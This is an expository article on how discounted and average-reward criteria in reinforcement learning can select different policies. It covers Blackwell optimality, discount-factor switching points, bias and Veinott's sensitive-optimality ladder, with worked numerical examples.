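# When Discounted and Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Choose Different Policies

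## The two criteria and how they are related

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. In a task that ends, such as a game of chess, the agent's score is the sum of its rewards. That sum is useless for tasks that go on forever, since a reward of 1 a day and a reward of 2 a day both add up to infinity. There are two standard ways around this. The discounted criterion counts each later reward a little less than the one before it, so that the sum stays finite. The average-reward criterion measures how much reward the agent gets per step in the long run. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) calls the discounted sum the most popular criterion in the field and notes a growing interest in the average. The two criteria often favour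 the same behaviour, but when they don't, an agent that is optimal under one is suboptimal under the other.

### Decision problems and policies

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for which state comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) describes someone who looks at a system once a day, picks an action, receives an income and finds the system in a new state the next day. *Lecture notes Stochastic Optimization* (Koole, 2006) gives typical examples such as admitting customers to a queue, routing calls in a call centre and deciding when to buy a new car.

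In the car example, the car is either new or old, and the owner makes one decision a year. A new car brings a reward of 6 and is old the next year. The owner of an old car can keep it or trade it in. Keeping it brings a reward of 2, and the car is still old the next year. Trading it in brings a reward of 0 this year, because the price cancels the benefit, and a new car the next year. The task never ends, and nothing in it is random, so every transition probability is 0 or 1.

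A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the date or the history. It may choose actions at random, and if it doesn't, it is deterministic. The car problem has two deterministic stationary policies, Keep and Replace, which differ in what the owner does with an old car.

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, s for the starting state, and E for the expected value over whatever chance is involved. With a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the discounted value of a policy is

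V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

and its average reward, which the literature also calls the gain, is

g(s) = the limit, as T grows, of E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍T−1₎] / T.

Keep has an average reward of 2 whichever car the owner starts with, because one good year at the start does not change an average over infinitely many years. Replace gives rewards of 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on, which average 3.

Sometimes the task itself determines γ. If the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step, for reasons outside the agent's control, then the expected undiscounted total reward up to the end equals the discounted value, as Dewanto and Gallagher explain. An interest rate can also determine γ. In many tasks, though, neither applies, and the designer picks γ to keep the sums finite or to make an algorithm work properly. Disagreement between the two criteria is most awkward in those tasks, because which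 policy is preferred can then depend on a number chosen for convenience.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any starting state. Feinberg and Shwartz define it this way in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the subject, and so do most other authors. The value of a policy is a list with one entry per starting state, and Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, describes the comparison of such lists as a partial ordering. One policy can have a higher value than another from the first state and a lower value from the second, in which case neither is better. An optimal policy might therefore not exist.

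In a finite problem (finitely many states and actions) where every policy is available, the best policy need not depend on the starting state. For each γ, some deterministic stationary policy has the highest discounted value from every state. Some deterministic stationary policy also has the highest average reward from every state, though it may be a different policy. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) restates this average-reward result from Martin Puterman's standard textbook. The reason is easiest to see with discounting, where choosing well in one state never forces the agent to choose badly in another, so the best choices can be combined into a single policy.

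The guarantee no longer holds when some policies are unavailable. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricts the agent to a limited class of policies, so optimality depends on that class as well as on the decision problem. Such restrictions are routine because of function approximation, which represents values or policies with fewer parameters than a full table of states would need. Those parameters can express only some of the possible policies, called the representable policies.

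### Where a policy ends up

Average reward depends only on where the agent spends its time in the long run, so the theory distinguishes transient states from recurrent ones. A state is transient under a policy if the agent visits it only finitely many times, and recurrent otherwise. The same state can be transient under one policy and recurrent under another. Under Keep, "new" is transient because the owner drives a new car for at most one year, while "old" is recurrent. Under Replace, both states are recurrent.

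Recurrent states form closed groups. An agent that enters one never leaves and keeps returning to every state in it. A decision problem is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one such group. The car problem is unichain because the only group is "old" alone under Keep and both states under Replace. In a unichain problem, a policy's average reward is the same from every starting state.

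A problem is multichain if some stationary policy has two or more closed groups of states. For example, a school leaver who must join either the army or the navy for life has three possible states: undecided, army and navy. The policy of choosing the army has two closed groups, because anyone who starts in the navy stays there. That policy's average reward is the army's if the school leaver starts undecided or in the army, and the navy's if they start in the navy.

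A problem is communicating if, for any two states, some stationary policy can take the agent from the first to the second. The car problem is communicating and the candle problem is not. Suppose an agent lives in one of two towns and chooses each year whether to stay or move. This problem is communicating because the agent can always move, and it is multichain because the policy of always staying has two closed groups. The two properties are compatible because a problem is unichain only if every policy has a single closed group, whereas it is communicating as long as some policy leads from any given state to any other. In a communicating problem, the best achievable average reward is the same from every starting state, because the agent can always travel to wherever the rewards are best.

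These distinctions matter for learning or computing a policy. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) covers only communicating problems, so that a learner cannot get stuck somewhere bad while exploring. Many average-reward algorithms assume that the problem is unichain. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) cites a proof that checking this assumption is NP-hard even when every transition probability is known, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Discounted algorithms don't need the assumption, which is a good part of their appeal.

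### Taking the discounted value apart

Temporary gains and losses do not affect the average reward. A policy's bias measures them as the total, over all time, by which the rewards from a given state exceed or fall short of the average. Under Keep, an owner who starts with a new car gets 6, 2, 2, 2 and so on, and the average is 2. The surplus is 4 in the first year and 0 afterwards, so the bias is 4. For an owner who starts with an old car, the bias is 0.

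Under Replace, the rewards from a new car are alternately 3 above the average and 3 below it, so the running total of these differences alternates between 3 and 0 and never settles. By convention, the bias is then the long-run average of the running total, and Boone and Tuynman include this in their definition. The bias is therefore 1.5 from a new car and −1.5 from an old one.

With these two quantities the discounted value comes apart as follows:

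V(s) = g(s)/(1 − γ) + h(s) + e(s, γ)

Here h is the bias and e is a remainder that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. The terms come from splitting each reward into the average g and whatever is left over. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), so the average part contributes g/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, as in a worked case in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020). As γ approaches 1, discounting changes the leftovers less and less, so their discounted sum approaches their undiscounted total, which is the bias. The remainder is the difference between these two sums.

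Dewanto and Gallagher trace this formula to Blackwell's 1962 paper. For γ near 1, the remainder is a series in powers of (1 − γ)/γ whose coefficients depend on the policy and the starting state but not on γ. The remainder therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ.

In the car problem one can work out everything exactly. From a new car, Keep has the value 2/(1 − γ) + 4 with no remainder at all. Replace has the value 6/(1 − γ²), which is the same as 3/(1 − γ) + 1.5 plus a remainder of 1.5(1 − γ)/(1 + γ). Rounded to two decimals:

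| γ | Keep: first term + bias | Replace: first term + bias + remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 | 3.75 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 8 |
| 0.9 | 20 + 4 = 24 | 30 + 1.5 + 0.08 = 31.58 |
| 0.99 | 200 + 4 = 204 | 300 + 1.5 + 0.01 = 301.51 |

At γ = 0.2, Keep has the higher discounted return, although its average reward is lower. The policies tie at γ = 0.5, and Replace has the higher return above that. The bias favours Keep by 2.5 in every row. The first term favours Replace by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If the car starts out old, the sums differ, but the policies still tie at γ = 0.5.

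The same reasoning applies beyond the car example. Any advantage in average reward, however small, outweighs any fixed disadvantage in bias once γ is close enough to 1. A smaller advantage requires a γ closer to 1. If Replace's average reward had been higher by 0.001 a year instead of 1, with the same difference in bias, γ would have had to be at least about 0.9996 for Replace to come out ahead.

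### Blackwell's theorem

The expansion compares two policies with different averages, so it does not rule out the possibility that two policies with equal averages keep alternating as the best discounted policy as γ approaches 1. Blackwell showed that this cannot happen in a finite problem, because there is always a stationary policy that is discounted-optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal. Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards* describes the original proof as nonconstructive, meaning that it establishes that the policy exists without giving a way to find it.

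*Blackwell Optimality*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the usual modern proof in about a page, and Grand-Clément and Petrik give a version that follows Puterman. The proof starts with one policy, whose value in each state equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations, one per state, gives each value as a rational function of γ, which is one polynomial in γ divided by another. From a new car, Keep has the value (6 − 4γ)/(1 − γ) and Replace has 6/(1 − γ²).

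The difference between two policies' values is also a rational function of γ, so it is zero either for every γ or at only finitely many. For the car, the difference is 2γ(2γ − 1)/(1 − γ²), which is zero only at γ = 0 and γ = 0.5. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic stationary policies and starting states, so there are only finitely many values of γ at which any two policies change order, and the largest of these is below 1. Above that value, the order of the policies stays the same from every starting state, so a policy that is optimal at one γ is also optimal at every higher γ.

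The better policy can change many times as γ increases, though only finitely often. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which one action brings a reward of 1 immediately and another brings 0, then 6, then −8, with no rewards afterwards in either case. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which equals 1 at γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, so it is better than the first action between those values and worse outside them. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that one can build problems with any number of reversals, at any chosen discount factors. Raising γ slightly therefore doesn't guarantee a policy closer to the one that is best as γ approaches 1.

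The first term of the expansion links this to average reward. Suppose a Blackwell-optimal policy had a lower average reward than another policy from some state. The other policy's lead in the first term would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so it would have the higher discounted value for all γ near 1, contradicting Blackwell optimality. The same argument applies to every policy that is discounted-optimal at some γ beyond the last crossing. In a finite problem, then, there is a point below 1 past which every discounted-optimal policy also has the highest average reward from every state. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states the classical theorem with the same consequence and treats it as a way to move from the discounted setting to the average one. The proof relies on finiteness, because with infinitely many policies there may be no last crossing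 below 1.

The relation holds in only one direction, since a policy can have the highest average reward without being discounted-optimal for any γ. For example, the car owner could start in a third state, with an old car and a voucher worth 5 that must be cashed or thrown away in the first year, after which the car problem continues as before. Throwing the voucher away and then following Replace has an average reward of 3, which no policy exceeds. Cashing it and then following Replace gives a discounted return exactly 5 higher at every discount factor, including 0. The loss doesn't affect the average because it happens only once. It does affect the bias, so *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) uses the bias as a further criterion for choosing among policies with the same best average.

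Such cases can arise even without transient states like the year with the voucher. Dewanto and Gallagher write that if every state is recurrent under every policy, a policy with the highest average reward is also Blackwell-optimal, but this is too strong. Suppose another car owner always trades in an old car, for a reward of 0 that year, and decides only how to drive a new one. Hard driving gives a reward of 2 and leaves the car old by the next year. Gentle driving gives 1.5 and leaves an even chance that the car still counts as new. Both states are recurrent under either policy. Hard driving yields 2 every two years. Gentle driving yields 3 every three years on average, because there are two new years for each old one. Both policies therefore average 1 per year.

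Starting with a new car, hard driving has the discounted value 2/(1 − γ²), and gentle driving has 3/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)). At γ = 0.9, these values are 10.53 and 10.34. Hard driving has the higher value for every γ below 1 because it collects the same average reward slightly earlier in the cycle. Although gentle driving achieves the highest possible average reward, it is not optimal for any discount factor.

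## A small reward soon or a larger one later

Hard and gentle driving have the same average reward, so an agent that prefers hard driving because it discounts loses nothing in the long run. It does lose something when the later reward is also larger. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues against discounting in tasks that never end. It uses a minimal example of this conflict to show that the discount factor can decide which policy an agent settles on.

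### The two-choice problem

The agent has a choice only in state 0. Going left brings a reward of 1 at once, and going right brings a reward of 2 after five time steps. Either way, the agent returns to state 0 and chooses again. If both loops take five steps and the reward on the right comes on the fifth, always going left yields a repeating sequence of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, an average of 0.2 per step. Always going right yields a repeating sequence of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, an average of 0.4.

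Both loops return the agent to state 0 after five steps, so it is enough to compare one round of each. One round is worth 1 on the left and 2γ⁴ on the right, because the reward of 2 comes four steps later than the reward of 1. The two are equal when γ⁴ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.841. Left has the higher discounted value below that threshold, and right has the higher value above it.

For the value of going the same way forever, each round counts γ⁵ times as much as the one before, so the value of one round has to be divided by 1 − γ⁵. At state 0 this gives:

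| γ | Left: 1/(1 − γ⁵) | Right: 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵) | Higher discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | Left |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | Left |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | Right |
| 0.99 | 20.40 | 39.20 | Right |

The last row can be checked against the expansion into average reward, bias and remainder. From state 0, left has a bias of 0.4 and right has a bias of −0.8, so at γ = 0.99 the values are close to 20 + 0.4 and 40 − 0.8. The bias is 1.2 higher for left at every γ, while the average-reward term is 0.2/(1 − γ) higher for right. These differences are equal at γ = 5/6, or about 0.833. The true switching point is slightly different because of the remainder.

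In the car problem, Keep's advantage at low γ came from one good year that never recurred, but Left has no such one-off gain. An agent with γ = 0.8 faces the same choice every five steps and always goes left, giving up a reward of 1 each time. After 1,000 rounds it has collected a total reward of 1,000 instead of the 2,000 it could have had. Its choice never changes, because the comparison in state 0 is the same on every visit.

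The problem is unichain: an agent that always goes left settles in the left loop, one that always goes right settles in the right loop, and one that picks at random keeps visiting both. It is also communicating, since the agent can reach any state from any other. So the two criteria can disagree even when no choice is final and the agent can correct any mistake within five steps.

The disagreement persists even when the agent learns perfectly. Agents using Q-learning or Sarsa, two standard algorithms, estimate the discounted return that follows each action and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such an agent has γ = 0.8 and perfect estimates. In state 0, its estimates are 1.49 for going left and 1.31 for going right once and left ever after, so it goes left, and more training won't change that. Naik and colleagues conclude that for algorithms of this kind γ is part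 of the problem, not just a setting of the algorithm. Discounted values averaged over all the states of each loop would favour right at every γ, but the agent chooses in state 0 by comparing the values there.

### Loops of different lengths

*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* adapts an older example from Mahadevan, in which the loops have unequal lengths. The agent chooses between a printer loop of five steps and a mail loop of ten, and each loop gives a single reward on its last step. The printer loop averages 1 per step and the mail loop averages 2, so the rewards must be 5 and 20. The paper gives the second reward as 10, which must be a slip, because the mail loop would then also average 1 and the printer loop would have the higher discounted value at every γ above 0.

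An agent can finish the printer loop twice in the time the mail loop takes, so the two should be compared over ten steps. The discounted reward is then 5γ⁴ + 5γ⁹ for the printer loop and 20γ⁹ for the mail loop. Dividing both by 5γ⁴ gives 1 + γ⁵ and 4γ⁵, which are equal when γ⁵ = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.8027. An agent with a lower γ chooses the printer loop.

Mahadevan put the switching point at 0.75, which the 2020 paper corrects. He may have compared a single pass through each loop. Setting 5γ⁴ equal to 20γ⁹ gives γ⁵ = 1/4, so γ ≈ 0.758, close to his figure. That comparison leaves out the second printer reward, which the agent collects by finishing early and starting again.

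Near the switching point, the discounted values are a poor measure of how much the loops differ in average reward. At γ = 0.8 the printer loop is worth 3.05 and the mail loop 3.01, a difference of about 1 per cent, although the mail loop earns twice as much per step. At γ = 0.99 the values are 98 and 191, and their ratio is close to that of the average rewards.

A γ of 0.99, which is common in practice, gives the policy with the higher average in both examples. This is only because the loops are short and the rewards far apart. The two-choice problem is easy to change so that the switching point moves up:

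- If the reward on the right is 1.1 instead of 2, right still has the higher average (0.22 against 0.2), but an agent goes right only if γ is above 0.976.
- If the left loop takes three steps instead of five, left averages 1/3, which is still less than 0.4. The switching point is then about 0.942, because going left now brings the agent back to state 0 sooner.
- If both loops take 70 steps, with the 2 on the last step, a round on the right is worth 2 × 0.99⁶⁹ at γ = 0.99. That is 0.9997, just short of the 1 on the left, so the agent goes left.

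For any other fixed γ, a long enough loop causes the same failure. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* credits Schwartz with the point that discounted learning can miss the best policy on some problem, however close γ is to 1. Naik and colleagues point out that the γ required depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which designers usually don't know beforehand.

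### When a higher discount factor gives a worse policy

The car problem, the two-choice problem and the printer-and-mail problem each have one switching point. The policy chosen below it has a lower average reward than the policy chosen above it, so raising γ never lowers the average in these problems. This fits the idea of γ as a dial from short-term to long-term reward, but in other problems raising γ can lower the average.

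The better action can change more than once as γ increases. It changes twice in Grand-Clément and Petrik's example with rewards of 0, 6 and −8. But the rewards in that example soon stop, so every policy has an average reward of 0 and the reversals don't affect it. Choosing a different action can lower the average only if rewards recur.

*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction in which the better choice can switch repeatedly as the discount factor γ changes. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or travel around a loop. The rewards along the loop are, in order, the coefficients of a polynomial, which can be any polynomial with integer coefficients. One trip around the loop is worth the value of the polynomial at γ. Repeating the trip forever divides this value by a positive number,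 which doesn't change its sign. The loop is therefore better than staying when the polynomial is positive at γ and worse when it is negative.

A three-step loop with rewards of 2, −7 and 6 illustrates this. (The numbers are made up, not from the paper.) The discounted value of one trip is 2 − 7γ + 6γ², which factors into (2γ − 1)(3γ − 2). It is zero at γ = 1/2 and γ = 2/3, negative between them and positive on either side. The rewards add up to 1, so the loop averages 1/3 per step, while staying averages 0.

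| γ | First reward | Second, discounted | Third, discounted | One trip | Better action | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | −2.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 | Loop | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | 2 | −4.2 | 2.16 | −0.04 | Stay | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | −5.6 | 3.84 | 0.24 | Loop | 1/3 |

At γ = 0.4, the loss on the second step is discounted to 2.8. The initial 2 offsets most of it, and the final 6 makes up the rest. At γ = 0.6, the discounted loss is 4.2, and the final 6 is worth only 2.16, slightly less than the 2.2 needed to offset the rest. At γ = 0.8, the final reward is large enough to make the trip worthwhile again. A designer who raises γ from 0.4 to 0.6, hoping for a more far-sighted agent, therefore gets one that skips the trip and earns nothing.

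The low discount factor leads to the better long-run policy here only by luck, since the agent runs the loop for its first reward of 2. If the last reward were 4 instead of 6, the loop would lose 1 on every trip, for an average of −1/3 per step, and staying would be better in the long run. An agent with γ = 0.3 would still run the loop, since 2 − 2.1 + 0.36 is positive.

Multiplying by more factors can add any number of reversals. For example, multiplying 2 − 7γ + 6γ² by 5γ − 4 adds a reversal at γ = 4/5 and gives a four-step loop with rewards of −8, 38, −59 and 30. The rewards also add up to 1, so the loop averages 1/4, but an agent will run it only if γ is between 1/2 and 2/3 or above 4/5. As γ rises from 0 to 1, the average reward of the discounted-optimal policy goes from 0 to 1/4, back to 0, and then to 1/4 again. Allamigeon and colleagues use this construction to build problems in which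 the last reversal is extremely close to 1.

### Smallwood's intervals

A finite problem has only finitely many reversals. Dewanto and Gallagher credit Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. This follows from the same argument as Blackwell's theorem.

The two-choice problem has two intervals, which meet at 0.841. The loop with rewards of 2, −7 and 6 has three, and the same policy is optimal in the first and third. A policy can therefore stop being optimal as the discount factor rises, then become optimal again. A sensitivity check that tries only a few discount factors can miss this. In the loop problem, an agent behaves identically at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8 but differently at some values in between.

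Feinberg and He (2026) state the result more exactly in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The set of optimal policies stays the same inside each interval and changes only at the boundaries, which they call irregular points. Usually one policy replaces another at such a point, where both are optimal. But a second policy can also be optimal at a single γ and worse on both sides of it. Suppose the rewards around the loop are −1, 4 and −4. One trip then has a discounted value of −(2γ − 1)², which is zero at γ = 1/2 and negative elsewhere. At exactly γ = 1/2, running this loop forever is discounted-optimal even though it loses 1 every three steps.

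The optimal discounted value changes continuously with γ, even where the optimal policy switches. Feinberg and He prove a bound on how fast it can change. If γ goes from 0.84 to 0.85, no state's optimal value can change by more than a fifteenth of the largest absolute optimal value. In the two-choice problem, this step crosses the switching point. The optimal value in state 0 rises from 1.72 to 1.88, about 9 per cent, while the average reward of the optimal policy doubles. A plot of the optimal discounted value against γ would show only a slight kink at 0.841, which a reader might well miss.

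Feinberg and He show that if all states have the same optimal value at some γ, then the set of optimal policies is the same at every γ. When all states are equally good, it doesn't matter where an action leads, so the agent can take the highest immediate reward. The two-choice problem doesn't meet this condition, because an agent about to collect the 2 is better off than one that has just set out for it, by an amount that depends on γ.

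With only a handful of policies, one can find the intervals by hand by writing each policy's value as a function of γ and solving for where the values cross. This soon becomes impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method, going back to Smallwood, that finds the intervals by working through the whole range from 0 to 1. It always finishes, but nobody had proved a limit on how long it takes, and in 2023 they knew of no available implementation. So a designer who tries several discount factors usually can't tell whether they fall in the same interval, or whether the optimal policy switches again above the highest one tried.

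## Temporary states and the ties that average reward leaves

In the loop problems, the rewards keep recurring, so switching policies changes the average reward. When some rewards come only for a while, two policies can have the same average reward, and the discount factor then determines which one the agent follows.

### Why a finite stretch disappears

Suppose a corridor of a million rooms leads to the car problem. In each room the agent can pick up a reward of 1 or leave it, and then it moves on to the next room. A new car waits at the end, and from then on the agent follows Replace, which averages 3. Once the agent is well past the corridor, its average reward after T steps is about 3 − 3,000,000/T if it left every reward in the corridor, and about 3 − 2,000,000/T if it picked them all up. These averages are 1.5 and 2 at two million steps, and 2.997 and 2.998 at a billion. Both approach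 3 as T grows, so the two policies have the same average reward, even though one of them collected nothing in its first million steps.

A finite loss of any size leaves the long-run average reward unchanged, because a total loss of L lowers the average over T steps by L/T, which goes to zero as T grows.

Discounting has the opposite weakness in this problem. At γ = 0.99, the rewards in the corridor are worth almost exactly 100 from the first room. Everything after the corridor is multiplied by 0.99 to the power of a million, a decimal with more than 4,300 zeros after the point. The agent still chooses Replace at the car, because that choice depends on the values there. But a designer who compared policies only by their value in the first room could not tell Keep from Replace on any ordinary computer.

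### When a change of policy leaves the average alone

In a unichain problem, changing a stationary policy only in states that are transient under it leaves the average reward the same from every starting state, so the old and new policies tie. The agent still takes the same actions in the recurrent states, so it never leaves them, and they remain a closed group. Each policy in a unichain problem has only one closed group, so the agent ends up in this one wherever it starts and whatever it does on the way. Only the bias and the remainder can change, so any discounted preference between the two policies depends on those.

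The rule fails in multichain problems. In the problem of the two towns, the second town is transient under the policy of staying in the first town and moving there from the second. If the agent instead stays in the second town whenever it starts there, that town becomes a closed group with its own average. A temporary reward can then draw the agent into a permanently worse place, where its average reward is lower, so the policies do not tie.

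### Ten at once, or five with a chance of more

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) open *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* with a two-state example from Puterman's textbook in which every policy has an average reward of −1. Oyama gives the numbers in *Getting Started with a Simple Example*. In the first state, the agent can choose to leave, for a reward of 10, or to stay, for a reward of 5. If it chooses to stay, it still has a 50% chance of moving to the second state. There it receives −1 at every step and can never leave.

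The algebra is easiest if one adds 1 to every reward. This raises the value of every policy by the same amount, 1/(1 − γ), so it doesn't affect the comparison. Leaving now brings 11 and then nothing. Staying brings 6 for as long as the agent remains in the first state, and the chance of still being there halves at each step, so its value is

6(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = 12/(2 − γ)

This equals 11 when 12 = 22 − 11γ, which gives γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Below that, leaving has the higher discounted value, and above it staying does. Taking the 1/(1 − γ) off again gives the original values:

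| γ | Leave: 11 − 1/(1 − γ) | Stay: 12/(2 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 6 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | Leave |
| 10/11 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.95 | −9 | −8.57 | Stay |
| 0.99 | −89 | −88.12 | Stay |

An agent that always stays spends two steps in the first state on average, so it expects to collect 5 twice, the same 10 that leaving brings at once. Staying delays part of that 10, but it also delays the run of −1s by one step on average. The delay in receiving the 10 matters more to an agent with a low γ. As γ approaches 1, the loss from that delay vanishes and the benefit of avoiding one −1 remains, which is why the biases are 11 for leaving and 12 for staying.

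Setting γ above 10/11 selects the policy with the higher bias, but in practice γ can be too high. Dewanto and Gallagher maximise the discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. At γ = 0.99999 the two policies score −0.99989 and −0.99988, and an optimiser with limited precision can hardly distinguish them. They tested discount factors below the threshold, near it and extremely close to 1 on six small problems, with 1,681 starting points for the policy's two parameters. Learning generally ended closer to the highest attainable bias with the discount factor near the threshold than with the lowest or highest one.

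Their own method has no discount factor. It first raises the average reward until it stops improving, then raises the bias, with a logarithmic penalty that keeps the average from dropping. It did at least as well as discounting with a well-chosen γ, and better than discounting with a badly chosen one. The largest of the six problems had seven states, so the experiments show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about large tasks.

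### Veinott's ladder

Comparing first the average and then the bias is the start of a longer series of criteria, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to the operations researcher Arthur Veinott in 1969. Let D(γ) be the discounted value of a candidate policy minus that of a rival, both from the same starting state. For a whole number n from −1 upwards, the candidate is n-discount optimal if, against every rival and from every state,

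the limit of D(γ)/(1 − γ)ⁿ, as γ approaches 1, is at least 0.

For n = −1, the criterion multiplies the difference between two policies' discounted values by 1 − γ, which leaves only the difference in average reward as γ approaches 1. For n = 0, the difference is unscaled, so the policy with the higher average reward wins, or the one with the higher bias if the averages tie. For n = 1, the difference is divided by 1 − γ, which magnifies any difference that remains when both average and bias tie. A policy that meets the criterion for one value of n also meets it for all lower values, and a policy that meets it for every n is Blackwell-optimal.

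One can also define the successive terms without taking limits. At each step, the bias is the surplus, relative to the average reward, that the agent still expects to collect. Adding up the biases along the agent's path and reversing the sign gives the next term, which is higher for a policy that collects the same surplus sooner. Boone and Tuynman define each further term from the previous one in the same way, using the same convention as for the bias when a sum keeps oscillating.

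Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the need for a third rung with a problem of three states, also based on one of Puterman's. Two policies reach a final state where the reward is 0 for ever, and each collects a total of 2 on the way. Rewards that fit this description are 2 for going straight to the final state, or 1 for going to a middle state and another 1 for going on from there. The terms from the first state, with those of the previous example for comparison, are:

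| Policy | Average | Bias | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, for 10 | −1 | 11 | −11 |
| Stay, for 5 | −1 | 12 | −24 |
| Straight to the end, for 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Through the middle, for 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |

For the route through the middle, the outstanding surplus is 2 at the first state and 1 at the middle one, so the third term is −(2 + 1) = −3. The straight route has the better third term. It also has the higher discounted value, since 2 is more than 1 + γ for every γ below 1. The difference is 1 − γ. Divided by (1 − γ)^n, it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1 when n = 0, but equals exactly 1 when n = 1. In the other problem, leaving has the better third term, but this doesn't matter because the policies already differ in bias, which is compared first.

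Longer ties are easy to build. Suppose the agent can go straight to a final state for a reward of 0, or go there through two middle states for rewards of 1, −2 and 1. The longer route is worth 1 − 2γ + γ², or (1 − γ)². The routes tie on average, on bias and on the next term, and the longer one wins at n = 2. With one more state on the path and rewards of 1, −3, 3 and −1, the tie lasts until n = 3. Dewanto and Gallagher cite Puterman's result that n = N − 2 is always enough in a unichain problem with N states, so this pattern gives the longest possible ties for a given number of states. The example with 10 and 5 has two states, and the bias, at n = 0, settles it.

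Policies that differ only in recurrent states can also tie on average reward. Hard and gentle driving both have an average reward of 1, but starting from a new car their biases are 1/2 and 1/3, so hard driving is better when the tie is broken by bias.

The second rung can be defined without discounting. In the example with 10 and 5, leaving earns a total of 11 − T after T steps. Staying earns an expected total of 12 − T − 12/2ᵀ, which is lower for the first three steps and higher from the fourth on. Veinott proposed comparing such totals, averaged over longer and longer horizons so that oscillations cancel. Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, proved Veinott's conjecture that some stationary policy is optimal by this standard. Miller and Veinott developed an algorithm for the top rung. It improves a policy step by step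 until the policy is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. *Normalized Markov Decision Chains I; Sensitive Discount Optimality* extends the algorithm to problems whose transition weights need not be probabilities.

### Tasks that end

Chess and other tasks that end fit into the same framework if one adds a final state, in which the agent stays for ever with a reward of 0. Every policy that is sure to finish then has an average reward of 0. A chess program that loses every game ties with one that wins every game. Dewanto and Gallagher include a case like this among their six problems, a grid of four cells in which the agent has to reach the opposite corner. All 16 deterministic policies average 0, while their biases from the start range from −17 to 0.778. (The paper describes only a cost of 1 per move. The best policies need 20/9 moves on average and the worst need 20, so the reported figures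 fit if reaching the goal also brings 3.)

In such a model, the second criterion is the ordinary total reward, which most people would want to maximise in a task that ends. Policies can also tie on total reward, as they do in the three-state problem.

Dewanto and Gallagher propose a different repair, which is to model the restart. In place of the final state they put a resetting state, where the only action brings a reward of 0 and takes the agent to a new starting state, drawn from the start distribution. The agent now plays one episode after another without end. This requires that every stationary policy finishes the episode sooner or later, and that the task has no discounting of its own. The average reward becomes

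expected total per episode / (expected number of steps per episode + 1)

where the extra 1 is the step spent on resetting. In the problem with three states, the straight route now averages 2/2 = 1 and the route through the middle averages 2/3, so there is no tie left to break.

In their experiments on two tasks that end, learning with the restart model reached the same performance as learning with the total reward, but faster. They take this as a sign that both models have the same optimal policy. That holds for their grid tasks, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives −1. If an episode takes M moves on average, the total reward is 2 − M and the average reward is (2 − M)/(M + 1), and both are highest when M is as small as possible.

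Maximising average reward with restarts does not always maximise total reward per episode, because the restart model favours shorter episodes. Suppose an agent can finish an episode in one step for a reward of 2, or in three steps for a total of 3. The longer episode has the higher total, but if a restart takes one step, it averages only 3/4 per step, while the shorter one averages 2/2 = 1. A chess program that wins 60 per cent of its games in 80 moves each likewise has a lower average than one that wins half of them in 40. Someone who wants the best result per game should therefore use the total reward, or the second rung, and keep the restart model for tasks where time spent on one episode delays the next.

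### What a learner can find out

So far we have assumed that the rewards and transition probabilities are known. A learner has to estimate them from noisy experience, which makes an exact tie hard to recognise. Boone and Tuynman asked which optimality criteria on the ladder a learner can meet when it explores an unknown communicating problem and keeps recommending the policy it currently thinks best.

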